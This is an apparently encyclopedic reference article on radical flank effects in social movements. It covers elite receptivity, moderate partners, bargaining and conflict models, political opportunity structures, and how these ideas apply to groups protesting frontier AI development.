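# Elite receptivity and moderate partners as conditions for positive radical flank effects

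## What the radical flank effect is and what the claim about elites says

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a social movement's radicals do to its moderates. Large movements usually contain several organisations that share a cause but disagree about how much to demand and how hard to press for it. The radical flank consists of the groups whose demands or tactics are least acceptable to the wider public and to the movement's targets, which are the companies, officials or governments whose conduct the movement wants to change. The effect is positive if the radicals make it easier for the moderates to get what they seek, and negative if they make it harder.

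American labour history offers an example of a positive effect. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, cite work showing that collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised workers in the early twentieth century. As an example of a negative effect, *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Farrer and Klein, which found that the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. Radical flanks can also harm moderates if the authorities respond to the violence of a few by repressing everyone, or if ordinary supporters decide to stay at home.

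In *Radical Flank Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, distinguishes "radical" from "moderate" groups by how legitimate outside audiences find their objectives, rhetoric and tactics. The labels therefore don't indicate whether a group is right, and they can change over time. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book on civil rights, repeats his observation that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a leading moderate group in the 1960s, had once counted as radical.

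Scholars also call groups radical for different reasons. Chenoweth and Schock distinguish a group's methods, the extent of the change it seeks, and its rhetoric, ideology and readiness to compromise. A group may be radical in one of these respects and moderate in another. For example, a group that blocks a road to win a modest reform is radical in its methods but not in its goals.

### Where the idea came from

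The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in 1975, in a book on the American women's liberation movement. She applied it to lesbian and socialist feminists, among others, whose goals went beyond those of most women's organisations. A reform group such as the National Organization for Women looked respectable beside them, and Freeman argued that this increased its bargaining power.

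Haines took up the idea in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights organisations and in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book, Haines argued that the growth of Black radicalism made the mainstream organisations more successful and furthered many of the goals of moderate Black leaders. Many people at the time believed instead that militant Black activists had damaged the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash.

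Haines's main evidence was that the moderate organisations' outside income rose as the radicals became prominent. He also pointed to the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s, which met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League, including integrated schools and protection for Black voters. On Haines's reading, as Morgan summarises it, government officials faced with both radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. The book gives less space to legislation than to money, but the claim about elites comes from the argument about legislation. That claim depends on a decision by the people under pressure, which donors do not make when they give more to a moderate organisation.

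### Support, money and concessions

Researchers have studied at least three different outcomes under the name "radical flank effect." Radicals may change how many people support the moderates, how much money and other resources the moderates have, or what the target concedes. Dasch and colleagues give this variety as one reason why published findings on radical flanks conflict.

Public support is the easiest of the three to study by experiment. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. Participants supported a moderate faction more when the same movement also had a radical flank.

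Dasch and colleagues made a similar comparison. In their British experiment, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about a university that had cut back the green food at its catered events. Every version described a peaceful main protest group in the same words, alongside a second group. In some versions the second group was also peaceful, while in others it harassed passers-by and held a demonstration at which a security guard was hurt. The main group drew more support when the second group was violent. In a parallel American experiment about fracking, with 455 people, the contrast mostly reduced support for the radicals.

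These experiments were carefully designed, and the random assignment of articles lets the researchers conclude that the contrast caused the change. But in the experiments of Dasch and colleagues, "support" meant an intention to join a protest, give money or share posts on social media. The researchers did not ask whether the university would restore the food, and they could not have observed its response because it was fictional. The American experiment gives another reason for caution, because participants who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the groups' tactics, and a company or ministry under pressure is seldom sympathetic. Its managers may notice and care that the public has warmed to the moderates, but experiments on public support do not measure whether they do.

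Money raises a similar problem. Chenoweth and Schock class funding and support as process goals, which a movement needs along the way, and criticize earlier writers, including Haines, for conflating them with final outcomes. Donations may pay for the lawyers and lobbyists who later win a concession, but they may also rise while voters turn against the cause. Chenoweth and Schock illustrate this danger with research by Omar Wasow that links violent protest in the 1960s and 1970s to Republican votes.

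The claim about elites concerns concessions, which are changes in what the target does, such as passing a new law, signing a contract or withdrawing a product from sale. Good polling for the moderates or a meeting with a minister may lead to a concession but is not one itself.

### The four conditions

"Elites" here means the people who decide for a target, such as executives, legislators and senior officials. According to the claim, radicals help moderates to win concessions from them when four conditions hold together:

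1. The target feels the pressure. Its leaders expect to lose something they value, such as revenue, votes or public order, if the pressure goes on. That expected loss is the disruption cost.
2. The target can concede. Its leaders have the authority and the means to grant the demand, and the target could bear what granting it would take away, the concession cost.
3. The target wants to concede. Its leaders would rather give something up than hold out, or than try to break the movement.
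4. The target has an acceptable moderate partner. This is a group in the movement that the target will deal with, that will accept less than the radicals demand, and that can make a deal worth having.

Ability and willingness to concede, the second and third conditions, together make up elite receptivity.

Suppose socialists agitate for workers' control of a mill while a more moderate union asks for an eight-hour day. If the agitation has never disrupted production, the owner feels no pressure and has little reason to talk to anyone. If it has, the owner may still be unable to shorten the day, because rival mills run ten-hour shifts and would take the business. An owner with high profit margins could afford the shorter day but might prefer to call the police. An owner who is ready to settle needs a union that the owner is willing to recognise and whose members would stop striking once it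 signed.

An owner's ability to concede is separate from the owner's willingness, but protesters see the same refusal whichever is missing. More disruption may change the mind of an owner who is able to concede but unwilling. If competition from rival mills prevents the owner from conceding, more disruption won't remove that obstacle unless it reaches those mills too.

To meet the partner condition, moderates may have to be more than mild in manner and show the target that they stand apart from the radicals. McCammon, Bergner and Arch, cited by Chenoweth and Schock, found that conflict within the Texas women's movement helped the moderates, who could publicly distance themselves from the radicals and then appeal to political elites. The group that deals with officials need not be the moderates, however. *Waves of Contention* (2015), a study of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements,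 identifies a separate conservative flank that links a movement to state officials, with the moderates as a bridge between that flank and the radicals. A target looking for a partner may therefore choose a group more cautious than the best-known moderates.

### What would count against the claim

Two kinds of cases would count against the claim. In the first, radical pressure wins a concession from a target that had no moderate partner. The target might give in to the radicals themselves or change its conduct without dealing with anyone. Such cases would suggest that a moderate partner is unnecessary. In the second, all four conditions hold and the target still concedes nothing, which would mean that the conditions are not sufficient. Politics is untidy, so refuting the claim would take repeated exceptions rather than a single one.

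The test works only if the evidence for the conditions is independent of the result. If we infer that a target was willing to concede because it did, or unwilling because it refused, no result could count against the claim. Evidence of willingness has to come from elsewhere, such as what leaders said in private before they decided, or open disagreement among them.

Cases that fit the claim also need some suspicion. Moderates sometimes win because they organised well, or because an election brought their friends to power, and the radicals happened to be active in the same years. Chenoweth and Schock list such rival explanations for the campaigns they study, including the opponent's capacity for repression, the campaign's organisation and participation rate, and timing. They also point out that a violent flank may help and hurt the same campaign at once, for example by shielding marchers from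 the police while frightening other people away from the march, so that the net effect is close to zero. A concession therefore counts as a positive radical flank effect only if there is some reason to think that the moderates would have got less, or got it later, without the radicals.

### The groups that press for limits on AI

Several organisations now press governments and frontier AI companies, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to slow down or stop. Four names come up repeatedly:

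- Stop AI uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of AI companies' offices.
- PauseAI holds lawful protests for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems.
- ControlAI campaigns among the public and in parliaments for a ban on superintelligent AI.
- METR is an independent evaluator: its staff test AI models and report on the risks, and it is not a protest group.

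Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came from PauseAI, whose leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out."

ControlAI does not organise demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and it pays popular video makers to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of these collaborations drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew about 8,000.

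Whether these groups seem radical or moderate depends on the observer. ControlAI's methods are among the mildest, but in *Superintelligent AI* it demands that governments prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Few demands would be less welcome to a company trying to build such a system. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in both the United States and Britain that would impose a ban. To the sponsors of those bills, ControlAI is an ally with a reasonable request. PauseAI also combines lawful tactics with a demand that would halt its targets' main line of work. This combination may be typical of the movement. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

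Even a single protest can divide its audience. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that police arrested at least four of them for blocking the doors. The same event seemed far too friendly to the company to Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*. Some signs were inside jokes, others appealed to Anthropic's conscience, and a reporter might have taken the protest for a minor quarrel among insiders.

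Outsiders may also miss distinctions that matter greatly inside a movement. In April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, but both still faced questions about him. Elmore told Goldman that people would in time learn to tell the groups apart. Until the executives and officials under pressure can tell them apart, PauseAI's break with Stop AI does little to make PauseAI an acceptable partner.

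## Why a target under pressure may settle with moderates

A preemptive concession is one a target makes to moderates to prevent gains or disruption it expects from radicals. The radicals need not have done much damage yet, as long as the target's leaders expect them to.

In the mill example, socialists agitate for workers' control while a union asks for an eight-hour day. The agitation threatens strikes and lost orders, so the owner expects to lose more money by holding out and looks for a cheaper way to end the trouble. The owner won't settle with the socialists, because workers' control would mean losing the mill. The union offers a less costly deal, in which its members keep working if the owner shortens the day. The deal also weakens the socialists, because workers who mainly wanted shorter hours now have them, and fewer will risk their wages for workers' control. The socialists who remain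 are easier to ignore, fire or prosecute.

The union and the socialists need not have coordinated. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016), a study of how activists bargain with companies, points out that the effect does not require two groups to play good cop and bad cop. One of its examples is Wal-Mart, which in 2005 began working with the Environmental Defense Fund, a moderate group, to reduce its environmental footprint. The partnership gave Wal-Mart expertise, a better reputation and some protection from more confrontational environmentalists.

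### A decision rule

A simple rule can express the target's choice. It is an illustration devised for this reference, and its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- D is the disruption cost of holding out.
- q is the share of D that a deal with the moderates would remove.
- C is the concession cost of granting the demand.
- R is the cost of being seen to yield.
- L is what the target loses to rivals who do not concede.

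The distinction between D and C follows the political scientist Joseph Luders, who classifies targets by these two costs.

A target that holds out loses D. A target that settles loses C + R + L, and it also bears the disruption that the deal fails to stop, which is (1 − q)D. Settling is cheaper if D > C + R + L + (1 − q)D, which simplifies to:

**Concede if qD > C + R + L.**

Dividing by q gives the disruption cost above which the target settles, D* = (C + R + L)/q.

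Suppose the mill owner expects the agitation to cost 10, a deal with the union would remove 60% of that cost, the shorter day would cost 3, and being seen to yield would cost 1. No rival stands to gain. The owner concedes because the deal saves 6 and costs 4. The table shows what happens when one value changes at a time.

| Case | Change | qD | C + R + L | D* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
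| Starting case | None | 6 | 4 | 6.7 | Concede |
| No partner | q falls to 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 40 | Refuse |
| Rivals gain | L rises to 4 | 6 | 8 | 13.3 | Refuse |
| Violence | R rises to 4 | 6 | 7 | 11.7 | Refuse |

Without a union, the owner could still shorten the day, but nobody could call off the strikes in return. The socialists would have to make the agitation four times as costly to the owner before a concession was worthwhile. The rule multiplies the effect of pressure by the effect of having a moderate partner, so neither achieves much alone. This matches the claim about elites, but the example assumes it rather than showing it.

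The socialists could also press hard enough to outweigh L, the owner's loss to rival mills, but an agreement that covered those mills too would remove that loss. Baron and colleagues describe a similar agreement in banking. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting up common standards, the Equator Principles, which 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted a decade later. The case counts somewhat against the need for a moderate partner, because Baron and colleagues name no moderate group that Citigroup settled with. L may be the largest term for a company racing to build AI.

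Violence raises R because it makes yielding look like surrender, but it may also raise D, the disruption cost. With R at 4, the owner would still concede if the violence pushed D above 11.7. Escalation therefore brings the owner closer to conceding only if q times the increase in D is larger than the increase in R. If q is small, almost no escalation will meet this condition.

The rule leaves out a lot. An owner who can cheaply call the police does not face a loss of 10, so D should be the cost of the best alternative to settling. The quantities also affect one another, since radicals who carry on after the deal lower q. The owner must guess every value, and the union and the socialists have reasons to mislead the owner about several of them.

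### What the moderates need from a deal

Moderates can also refuse, and will accept only if they gain more from the concession than they lose in support by taking it. Suppose that an eight-hour day is worth 5 to the union, and that it will lose 2 by settling, as angry members leave for the socialists. The union accepts. If the owner offers a nine-hour day instead, C may fall to 1, but the offer may be worth only 1.5 to the union, which would then refuse. The concession with the lowest C may therefore produce no deal.

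Moderates lose support because their followers cannot be sure whose side they are on. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue that when two groups compete to lead a population, each has an incentive to prove that its members are "zealots" and not "sellouts." They give three reasons why people may prefer the more militant group. First, a hard-line negotiator turns down deals that the people would accept, which may force a better offer. Second, if the opponent never meant to compromise, a fight is coming anyway and zealots will be useful in it. Third, the income and power that come with office may tempt leaders to settle on bad terms.

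Kydd and Walter's examples are armed groups such as Hamas and Fatah, but the suspicion is just as familiar in unions and environmental groups. It also limits how friendly a moderate partner can appear. When a union leader praises the owner's generosity, the deal becomes more pleasant for the owner, but it is harder to persuade the members to accept it.

### Companies that compete for a moderate partner

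Baron and colleagues built the model that comes closest to the radical flank effect. It has two fictional companies, Adcom and Tracker, that identify internet users for advertisers. A cooperative group, PrivacyPlus, will endorse a company that protects users' privacy, but it can work with only one. A confrontational group, Stryker, then campaigns against the other. Each company makes PrivacyPlus an offer, x, the advertising revenue it will give up to protect privacy.

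Let r be the value of the endorsement, h the harm that Stryker's campaign would do, and x the dollar cost of the privacy a company offers. The company that PrivacyPlus chooses ends up with r − x, while the other loses h. A company therefore gains by outbidding the other as long as r − x > −h, or x < r + h. If PrivacyPlus has no favourite and the companies know it, they bid each other up to x = r + h. Although PrivacyPlus threatens nobody, it then gains another dollar's worth of privacy for every extra dollar of harm that Stryker threatens.

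The same equation implies that the winning company ends up with r − (r + h), or −h, which is also the losing company's outcome. Because the companies compete for the only available partner, the moderates get the whole saving. A target with no rival bidders, like the mill owner, would probably keep part of it.

Baron and colleagues then put people into the four roles in an online experiment, with 837 usable responses. The endorsement was worth $20, and Stryker's campaign could do $30, $45 or $52 of harm, depending on its budget. Without favouritism, the model predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72. Average offers rose as the threat grew but were $8 to $14 lower than predicted, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to uncertainty about which company PrivacyPlus would favour.

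That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Baron and colleagues excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm increased, because they thought such people had probably misunderstood the game. The exclusion may have been sensible, but it removed the responses that would have contradicted the prediction. They also say they meant the experiment to calibrate the model, not to test it.

The choices of the people who played PrivacyPlus are more informative. They could pay for part of Stryker's campaign, and the first $10 raised the threatened harm from $30 to $45. They were not told in the briefing that a stronger campaign would bring PrivacyPlus better offers, but half of the 161 participants gave $10 and another 17% gave $20, while about a third gave nothing. Many people playing the moderates evidently worked out that stronger radicals could help their cause.

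The model's main limitation for the claim about elites is its assumption that the company Stryker attacks always concedes, by an amount equal to the harm. The company cannot sue, wait or call the police, and it loses nothing by being seen to yield. Baron and colleagues thus assume the receptivity that the claim treats as a condition. Their model explains how much moderates can get from a target that is going to concede something, but not which targets will concede.

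The model also treats the moderates' protection as complete, as if q were 1. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that real protection is less complete. Some confrontational groups may leave a company alone once it has a moderate partner, but more radical ones may not. In 2004, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two McDonald's restaurants in California while the company was working with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) on animal welfare. The protection may also cover only one issue. Unions, for example, kept campaigning against Wal-Mart regardless of environmentalists' views of the company.

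### When only the moderates settle

Moderates may be unable to end the disruption because they do not control the people causing it. *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) models this problem. In the model, a government offers a concession to an armed movement with a moderate and an extremist faction, which differ in how much they value defeating the government. Each faction either accepts the concession or fights on. A faction that accepts permanently gives up its weapons, but it can help the government find those who are still fighting.

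The moderates will accept any offer worth at least as much to them as fighting on. The extremists want more because they value victory more. The government therefore offers the moderates the least they will accept, and once they settle, the extremists control the movement. The extremists put more of its resources into violence than the moderates would have allowed, so violence increases after the concession unless the extremists have lost a large part of their money and recruits.

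Bueno de Mesquita also finds that the conflict should be shorter. If σ is the chance that the government defeats the extremists in a given round, and π is the chance that they defeat the government if they survive, the conflict lasts 1/(σ + (1 − σ)π) rounds on average. Help from former fighters raises σ, as does the government's extra effort against a more violent enemy. The extra violence raises π. Each change makes it more likely that one side wins soon.

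The case of ETA, the Basque separatist group, fits the first half of this prediction. ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people between 1978 and 1980. The second half of the prediction fits less well because the death toll stayed above its earlier level into the 1990s. In the decision rule, q may be negative at first and positive only over many years. A minister who soon faces an election may reasonably care more about the first year than about later ones.

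In Baron and colleagues' model, a stronger radical group always improves the offer to the moderates, but in Bueno de Mesquita's, the offer gets worse as the extremists gain control of the movement. The government only has to match what the moderates would get by fighting on, and fighting on becomes less attractive to them when the extremists decide how to fight. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that moderate leaders will therefore seek a deal when their control begins to slip, and that governments may help the moderates' rivals to make this happen sooner. By his account, Israel supported the emerging Islamist movement during the first Palestinian uprising as a challenge to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which eventually entered negotiations.

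The disagreement comes from which side has the better alternative to a deal. PrivacyPlus has two companies bidding for it and loses nothing by waiting, while the moderate faction has one government to deal with and a shrinking share of its own movement. Radicals are therefore more likely to enlarge a concession if the moderates have their own organisation and can do without a deal. If the radicals are displacing them, the moderates may get a deal sooner but on worse terms.

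Radicals may also help moderates even if the target concedes nothing. Gratton and Klose (2017), in *Moderating Conflicts with Radical Hardliners*, model a civil conflict in which a moderate faction stands between two extremist ones. More radical extremists can give the moderates such a strong reason to fight that the extremists stay out and the result is peaceful and moderate. This requires fighting to be costly enough; otherwise, radicalising the extremists produces more conflict. The moderates benefit because they try harder, which does not depend on elite receptivity.

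### Extremists who wreck deals

Extremists may also attack to stop a settlement. Kydd and Walter explain that a deal threatens extremists because ordinary people are less likely to support continued violence once moderates have reached a compromise. In November 1979, Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the American national security adviser, and photographs showed them shaking hands. Three days later, radicals in Tehran took 52 Americans hostage.

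Kydd and Walter model extremist attacks on peace deals in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002). They assume that the target sees whether an attack occurs, but cannot tell whether the moderates on the other side are sincere or how hard they are trying to restrain their own extremists. They conclude that extremists are most likely to wreck a deal when the target believes the moderates are strong.

A government learns little about whether moderate leaders are sincere from an attack they probably could not have prevented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government thinks the leaders are equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that insincere leaders let every planned attack go ahead. If the moderates are strong, sincere leaders would stop nine attacks in ten, so an attack cuts the probability that they are sincere from 50% to about 9%. If the moderates are weak, even sincere leaders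 could stop only one attack in ten, so an attack cuts that probability only to about 47%.

Kydd and Walter apply this to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader. His victory in the 1996 Palestinian election showed Israelis that he was popular and powerful, so when attacks continued, many concluded that he could have stopped them but chose not to.

This finding complicates the partner condition. A target wants moderates who are strong enough to deliver calm, because they make q larger. But the stronger it believes they are, the more a single attack by people outside their control damages its trust in them. A moderate leader may do better to promise less and say openly which groups will not listen. Kydd and Walter recommend that a third party monitor both sides, so that the target can judge the moderates by their efforts as well as by whether an attack happens.

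Researchers dispute how much of the violence after a deal comes from this kind of sabotage. Bueno de Mesquita counted deaths from Palestinian attacks in each month after the first Oslo agreement of September 1993. If extremists attack mainly to wreck deals, deaths should cluster around negotiations and elections. Between Oslo and the start of the second Palestinian uprising in September 2000, deaths were slightly higher in months with negotiations or elections, but the difference was not statistically significant. He concludes that violence increased partly because moderates had left the fight. The two explanations are compatible, since sabotage should cause brief peaks, while a change in who runs the movement should cause a lasting rise.

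### Concessions as a reward for threats

A target also has to consider whether settling will prompt others to make the same demand. If the owner of five mills shortens the day at one of them, workers at the other four may ask for the same. Suppose each of those four mills has an even chance of costing the owner a further 3. Settling then carries an added expected cost of 6, and the owner refuses a deal that an owner with a single mill would accept.

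Governments may reason similarly about separatists. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate one group if the country had many ethnic groups and if land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were less likely to face a second or third. In a later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would be costly.

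Later researchers with more complete data have disputed these results. The second result also has another possible explanation, because a government strong enough to refuse one group may be strong enough to discourage the next one anyway. But the argument still matters here even if it holds for only some governments. A target that expects many further demands has a reason to refuse even one that is easy to meet, and may therefore turn away moderates it finds acceptable.

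Dealing with moderates can help a target avoid appearing to give in to threats. An owner who signs a contract with a union can call it a sensible reform, which would be harder after a meeting with the socialists. The excuse works only if other workers believe it. If they think the socialists' threats produced the contract, they will conclude that threats work, as the owner feared.

*Moving Beyond Deterrence* offers some evidence on whether concessions encourage more threats, covering conciliatory and repressive Israeli actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Conciliatory actions were generally associated with less terrorism afterwards, although this varied by period. Repressive actions were associated with no change or with more terrorism. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that every concession invites another attack. It doesn't necessarily contradict Bueno de Mesquita,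 since violence could still rise after one major settlement even if conciliatory actions are generally followed by less terrorism. It also doesn't test Walter's argument, which is about other groups that might make demands of their own.

### Promises after the pressure fades

The moderates also have to worry that the owner could lengthen the day again once the strikes are over and the socialists have lost their following. Moderates who foresee this will not accept the deal.

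Bueno de Mesquita treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The government would like the former fighters' help without granting the concession, and they would like the concession without helping. Because the situation repeats, each side can punish the other by withdrawing its cooperation, but this threat has little force if the conflict is likely to end soon. If the concession is worth k per round and the burden of helping is c, former fighters who expect such punishment will go on helping as long as (k − c)/k is greater than the chance that the conflict ends in that round. With k at 4 and c at 1, that chance must be below 75%.

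So the government will not keep its promises if every faction settles, because with nobody left to fight, it no longer needs the former fighters' help. The moderates' security therefore depends on some extremists surviving, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests that moderates may be slow to eliminate them after a deal. This complicates the argument for preemptive concession, in which the target settles because it hopes to isolate the radicals. It also gives the target good reason for the mistrust that Kydd and Walter describe.

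The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that moderates who settle can never return to the fight. That may be roughly true of guerrillas who have come out of hiding, but a union can strike again. PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years, then began a public campaign against the company in 2009 over how its chickens were slaughtered. Moderates who keep their members, money and capacity to protest depend less on radicals to hold a target to its word. Laws and contracts can also help if a court will enforce them.

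Outside monitoring helps too, because moderates cannot punish a breach they never discover. Baron and colleagues describe how the office-supplies chain Staples stopped buying from a paper company over alleged deforestation in Indonesia, and resumed after the supplier pledged to preserve forests. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network was not satisfied and protested at Staples stores. The protests were a nuisance for Staples but may have made it less likely to let the monitoring lapse.

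## When elites can concede and want to

Two mill owners may face the same strikes and the same moderate union, yet only one may settle. Scholars of social movements attribute such differences largely to the political opportunity structure. This term refers to the features of a political system, such as divided elites and influential allies, that make a movement more or less likely to succeed.

The political scientist Peter Eisinger brought the idea into the study of protest in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), where he examined why some cities had more protests than others. He and his assistants read six months of 1968 newspapers from 43 cities and recorded 120 protests against local government, excluding riots. Protests were most common in cities with a mixture of open and closed features, not in the most closed cities, as we would expect if people protested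 because nobody in power would listen. Three or more protests occurred in 65% of the cities with an elected mayor, but in only 31% of those run by an appointed manager, who does not face election. Eisinger concluded that people often protest because they are impatient with a government that is responding, but too slowly.

His correlations were modest, and they concern how often people protested, not whether they won. Whether officials are willing to talk is also a poor guide to whether they will concede. They met or spoke with the protesters in 58% of cases but made concessions in only 15%, though some concessions may have come later, since officials postponed a decision in another 24%.

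Doug McAdam's 1982 book on the civil rights movement used the idea to explain change over time. As Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, summarise his account, African Americans gained room to organise as the cotton economy collapsed, lynchings declined, and Black people migrated, voted and moved toward the Democratic Party. Some parts of government also became more receptive to their claims. In 1996 McAdam proposed a short list of four dimensions, which Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, quote before criticising it:

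- how open the political system is
- how stable the alignments among elites are
- whether the movement has allies in the elite
- how able and inclined the state is to repress its opponents

The political scientist Sidney Tarrow defined opportunities more loosely, as features of the political environment that encourage people to act by changing their expectations of success or failure. His definition, like most of this early work, is about why people join movements. The conditions that lead people to protest may differ from those that lead a target to concede. Meyer and Minkoff cite research showing that American antinuclear activists reached their widest audiences when government policy was most hostile and they were least likely to change it.

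### States that can act and officials who will

Herbert Kitschelt came closer to the question of concessions in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He separated a political system's input structures, which determine how easily outsiders get a hearing, from its output structures, which determine how well the state can carry out a policy.

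Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* also looks at how officials usually treat challengers. Some try to include them, while others exclude and repress them. Kriesi calls a state strong if it can make decisions and enforce them, and weak if it struggles to do so because it divides power among regions, courts and other bodies. Combining the two distinctions gives four situations, and Kriesi illustrates each with one country.

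| | Officials tend to exclude challengers | Officials tend to include challengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state** | France: no veto and no concessions | Netherlands: no veto, but real concessions |
| **Weak state** | Germany: possible veto, no concessions | Switzerland: possible veto, no concessions |

The rows correspond roughly to ability and the columns to willingness. Kriesi expects policy to change in the movement's favour only in the Netherlands, where officials are both able and willing. Swiss officials are just as inclusive but have trouble introducing anything new. These predictions depend on rough classifications. Kitschelt, for instance, classed West Germany as closed to outsiders, whereas Kriesi calls it quite open because of its courts and federal system.

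### How divided elites help a movement, and how they block it

People call elites divided when leaders disagree about what to do or when the law spreads authority over several institutions. Disagreement generally helps a movement, but spreading authority makes it easier to stop a policy and harder to start one.

Leaders who disagree have reasons to look for support outside their own circle, since one who is losing an argument or an election may gain votes by adopting the movement's cause. Disagreement also makes repression riskier. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, draws on Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward to argue that disruption leads to concessions only when elites are split and electoral loyalties are unstable. A government that is sure of its majority can ignore or punish the protesters, but otherwise it may need the votes of people who sympathise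 with them.

An influential ally is a member of the elite who takes the movement's side, whereas a moderate partner belongs to the movement. Allies can introduce a bill, vote for it, or assure colleagues that the moderates will keep a bargain. Even sincere allies may have nothing to concede if they lack authority. Allies may also want something in return. In a passage that Goodwin and Jasper quote, Kriesi warns that a powerful ally can reduce an organisation's independence, and that close relations with the authorities can alienate its supporters.

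Spreading authority across several bodies makes it harder for a movement to win a new law but easier to block a project. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement wants a law that needs the consent of five bodies, and that each will agree with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose that the movement wants to stop a new power station that needs the same five approvals, each again with a probability of 80%. One refusal is enough, so the movement succeeds with a probability of about 67%, twice its chance of winning the law.

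The nuclear conflicts of the 1970s and 1980s fit this pattern fairly well. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the federal system to delay new plants, while Swiss citizens' groups used direct democracy. Delay was very useful to people who wanted nothing built, but it would have been much less useful to a movement that needed a government to create a new inspectorate.

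Fewer people can usually veto a concession in a company than in a legislature. King (2011) points out that a few senior managers make a corporation's decisions, and argues that disruption should therefore be an especially important way to influence it. Outsiders have fewer people to appeal to, but managers who decide to concede may also have fewer colleagues to persuade.

### Political mediation and the Townsend Plan

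According to the sociologist Edwin Amenta's political mediation model, the effect of a movement's size and tactics depends on who holds office and what those officials can do. If officials are sympathetic and have an administration capable of carrying out a new policy, a large membership and a steady flow of letters may be enough. If officials are hostile, the movement needs stronger methods, such as campaigning to remove them from office.

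Amenta's main case is the Townsend Plan, an organisation named after the California doctor Francis Townsend. It wanted the federal government to pay every American over sixty $200 a month, about twice the average wage in the mid-1930s. According to the publisher's description of Amenta's book *When Movements Matter*, the Townsend Plan organised two million older people into clubs. It never won the pensions it demanded, but it provided much of the political impetus behind old-age policy in those years.

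President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to draft social insurance legislation in June 1934, when there were still few Townsend clubs. He was therefore willing to act on poverty in old age before most of the pressure came. The resulting Social Security Act of 1935 created a contributory pension for many workers and gave the states federal money for Old Age Assistance, which supported old people in need. The clubs could make it politically risky to neglect these programmes, but they did not have to persuade the administration that the federal government should help the old.

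Comparing states gives a better test than the national story, because the same movement met different officials in each state. In *Age for Leisure?*, Amenta and colleagues examined state Old Age Assistance in the 1930s and 1940s, and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. They took account of public opinion, which might otherwise explain both a strong movement and a generous policy. Later work on the states' old-age programmes gave some support to political mediation, but also to explanations based on political institutions and the momentum of existing programmes.

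The Townsend case is stronger evidence for the importance of receptive officials than for the need for a moderate partner. The clubs made the extreme demand, and the administration answered with cheaper programmes that it had drafted itself. It did not need a moderate pension organisation to sign an agreement, because old people could be paid directly under a law.

### How southern businesses weighed their costs

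The decision rule is based on Joseph Luders's distinction between disruption cost and concession cost, which he applied to southern businesses facing civil rights protest. His four types are the combinations of high and low costs, each with its own predicted response. The examples here are well-known cases chosen to illustrate them.

| Type | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Predicted response | Example |
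|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodator | High | Low | Concede | Montgomery City Lines, 1956 |
| Vacillator | High | High | Waver between token concessions, talks and repression | Woolworth's, Greensboro, 1960 |
| Resister | Low | High | Refuse | Pickrick restaurant, Atlanta, 1964 |
| Conformer | Low | Low | Follow local custom | Woolworth's, San Antonio, 1960 |

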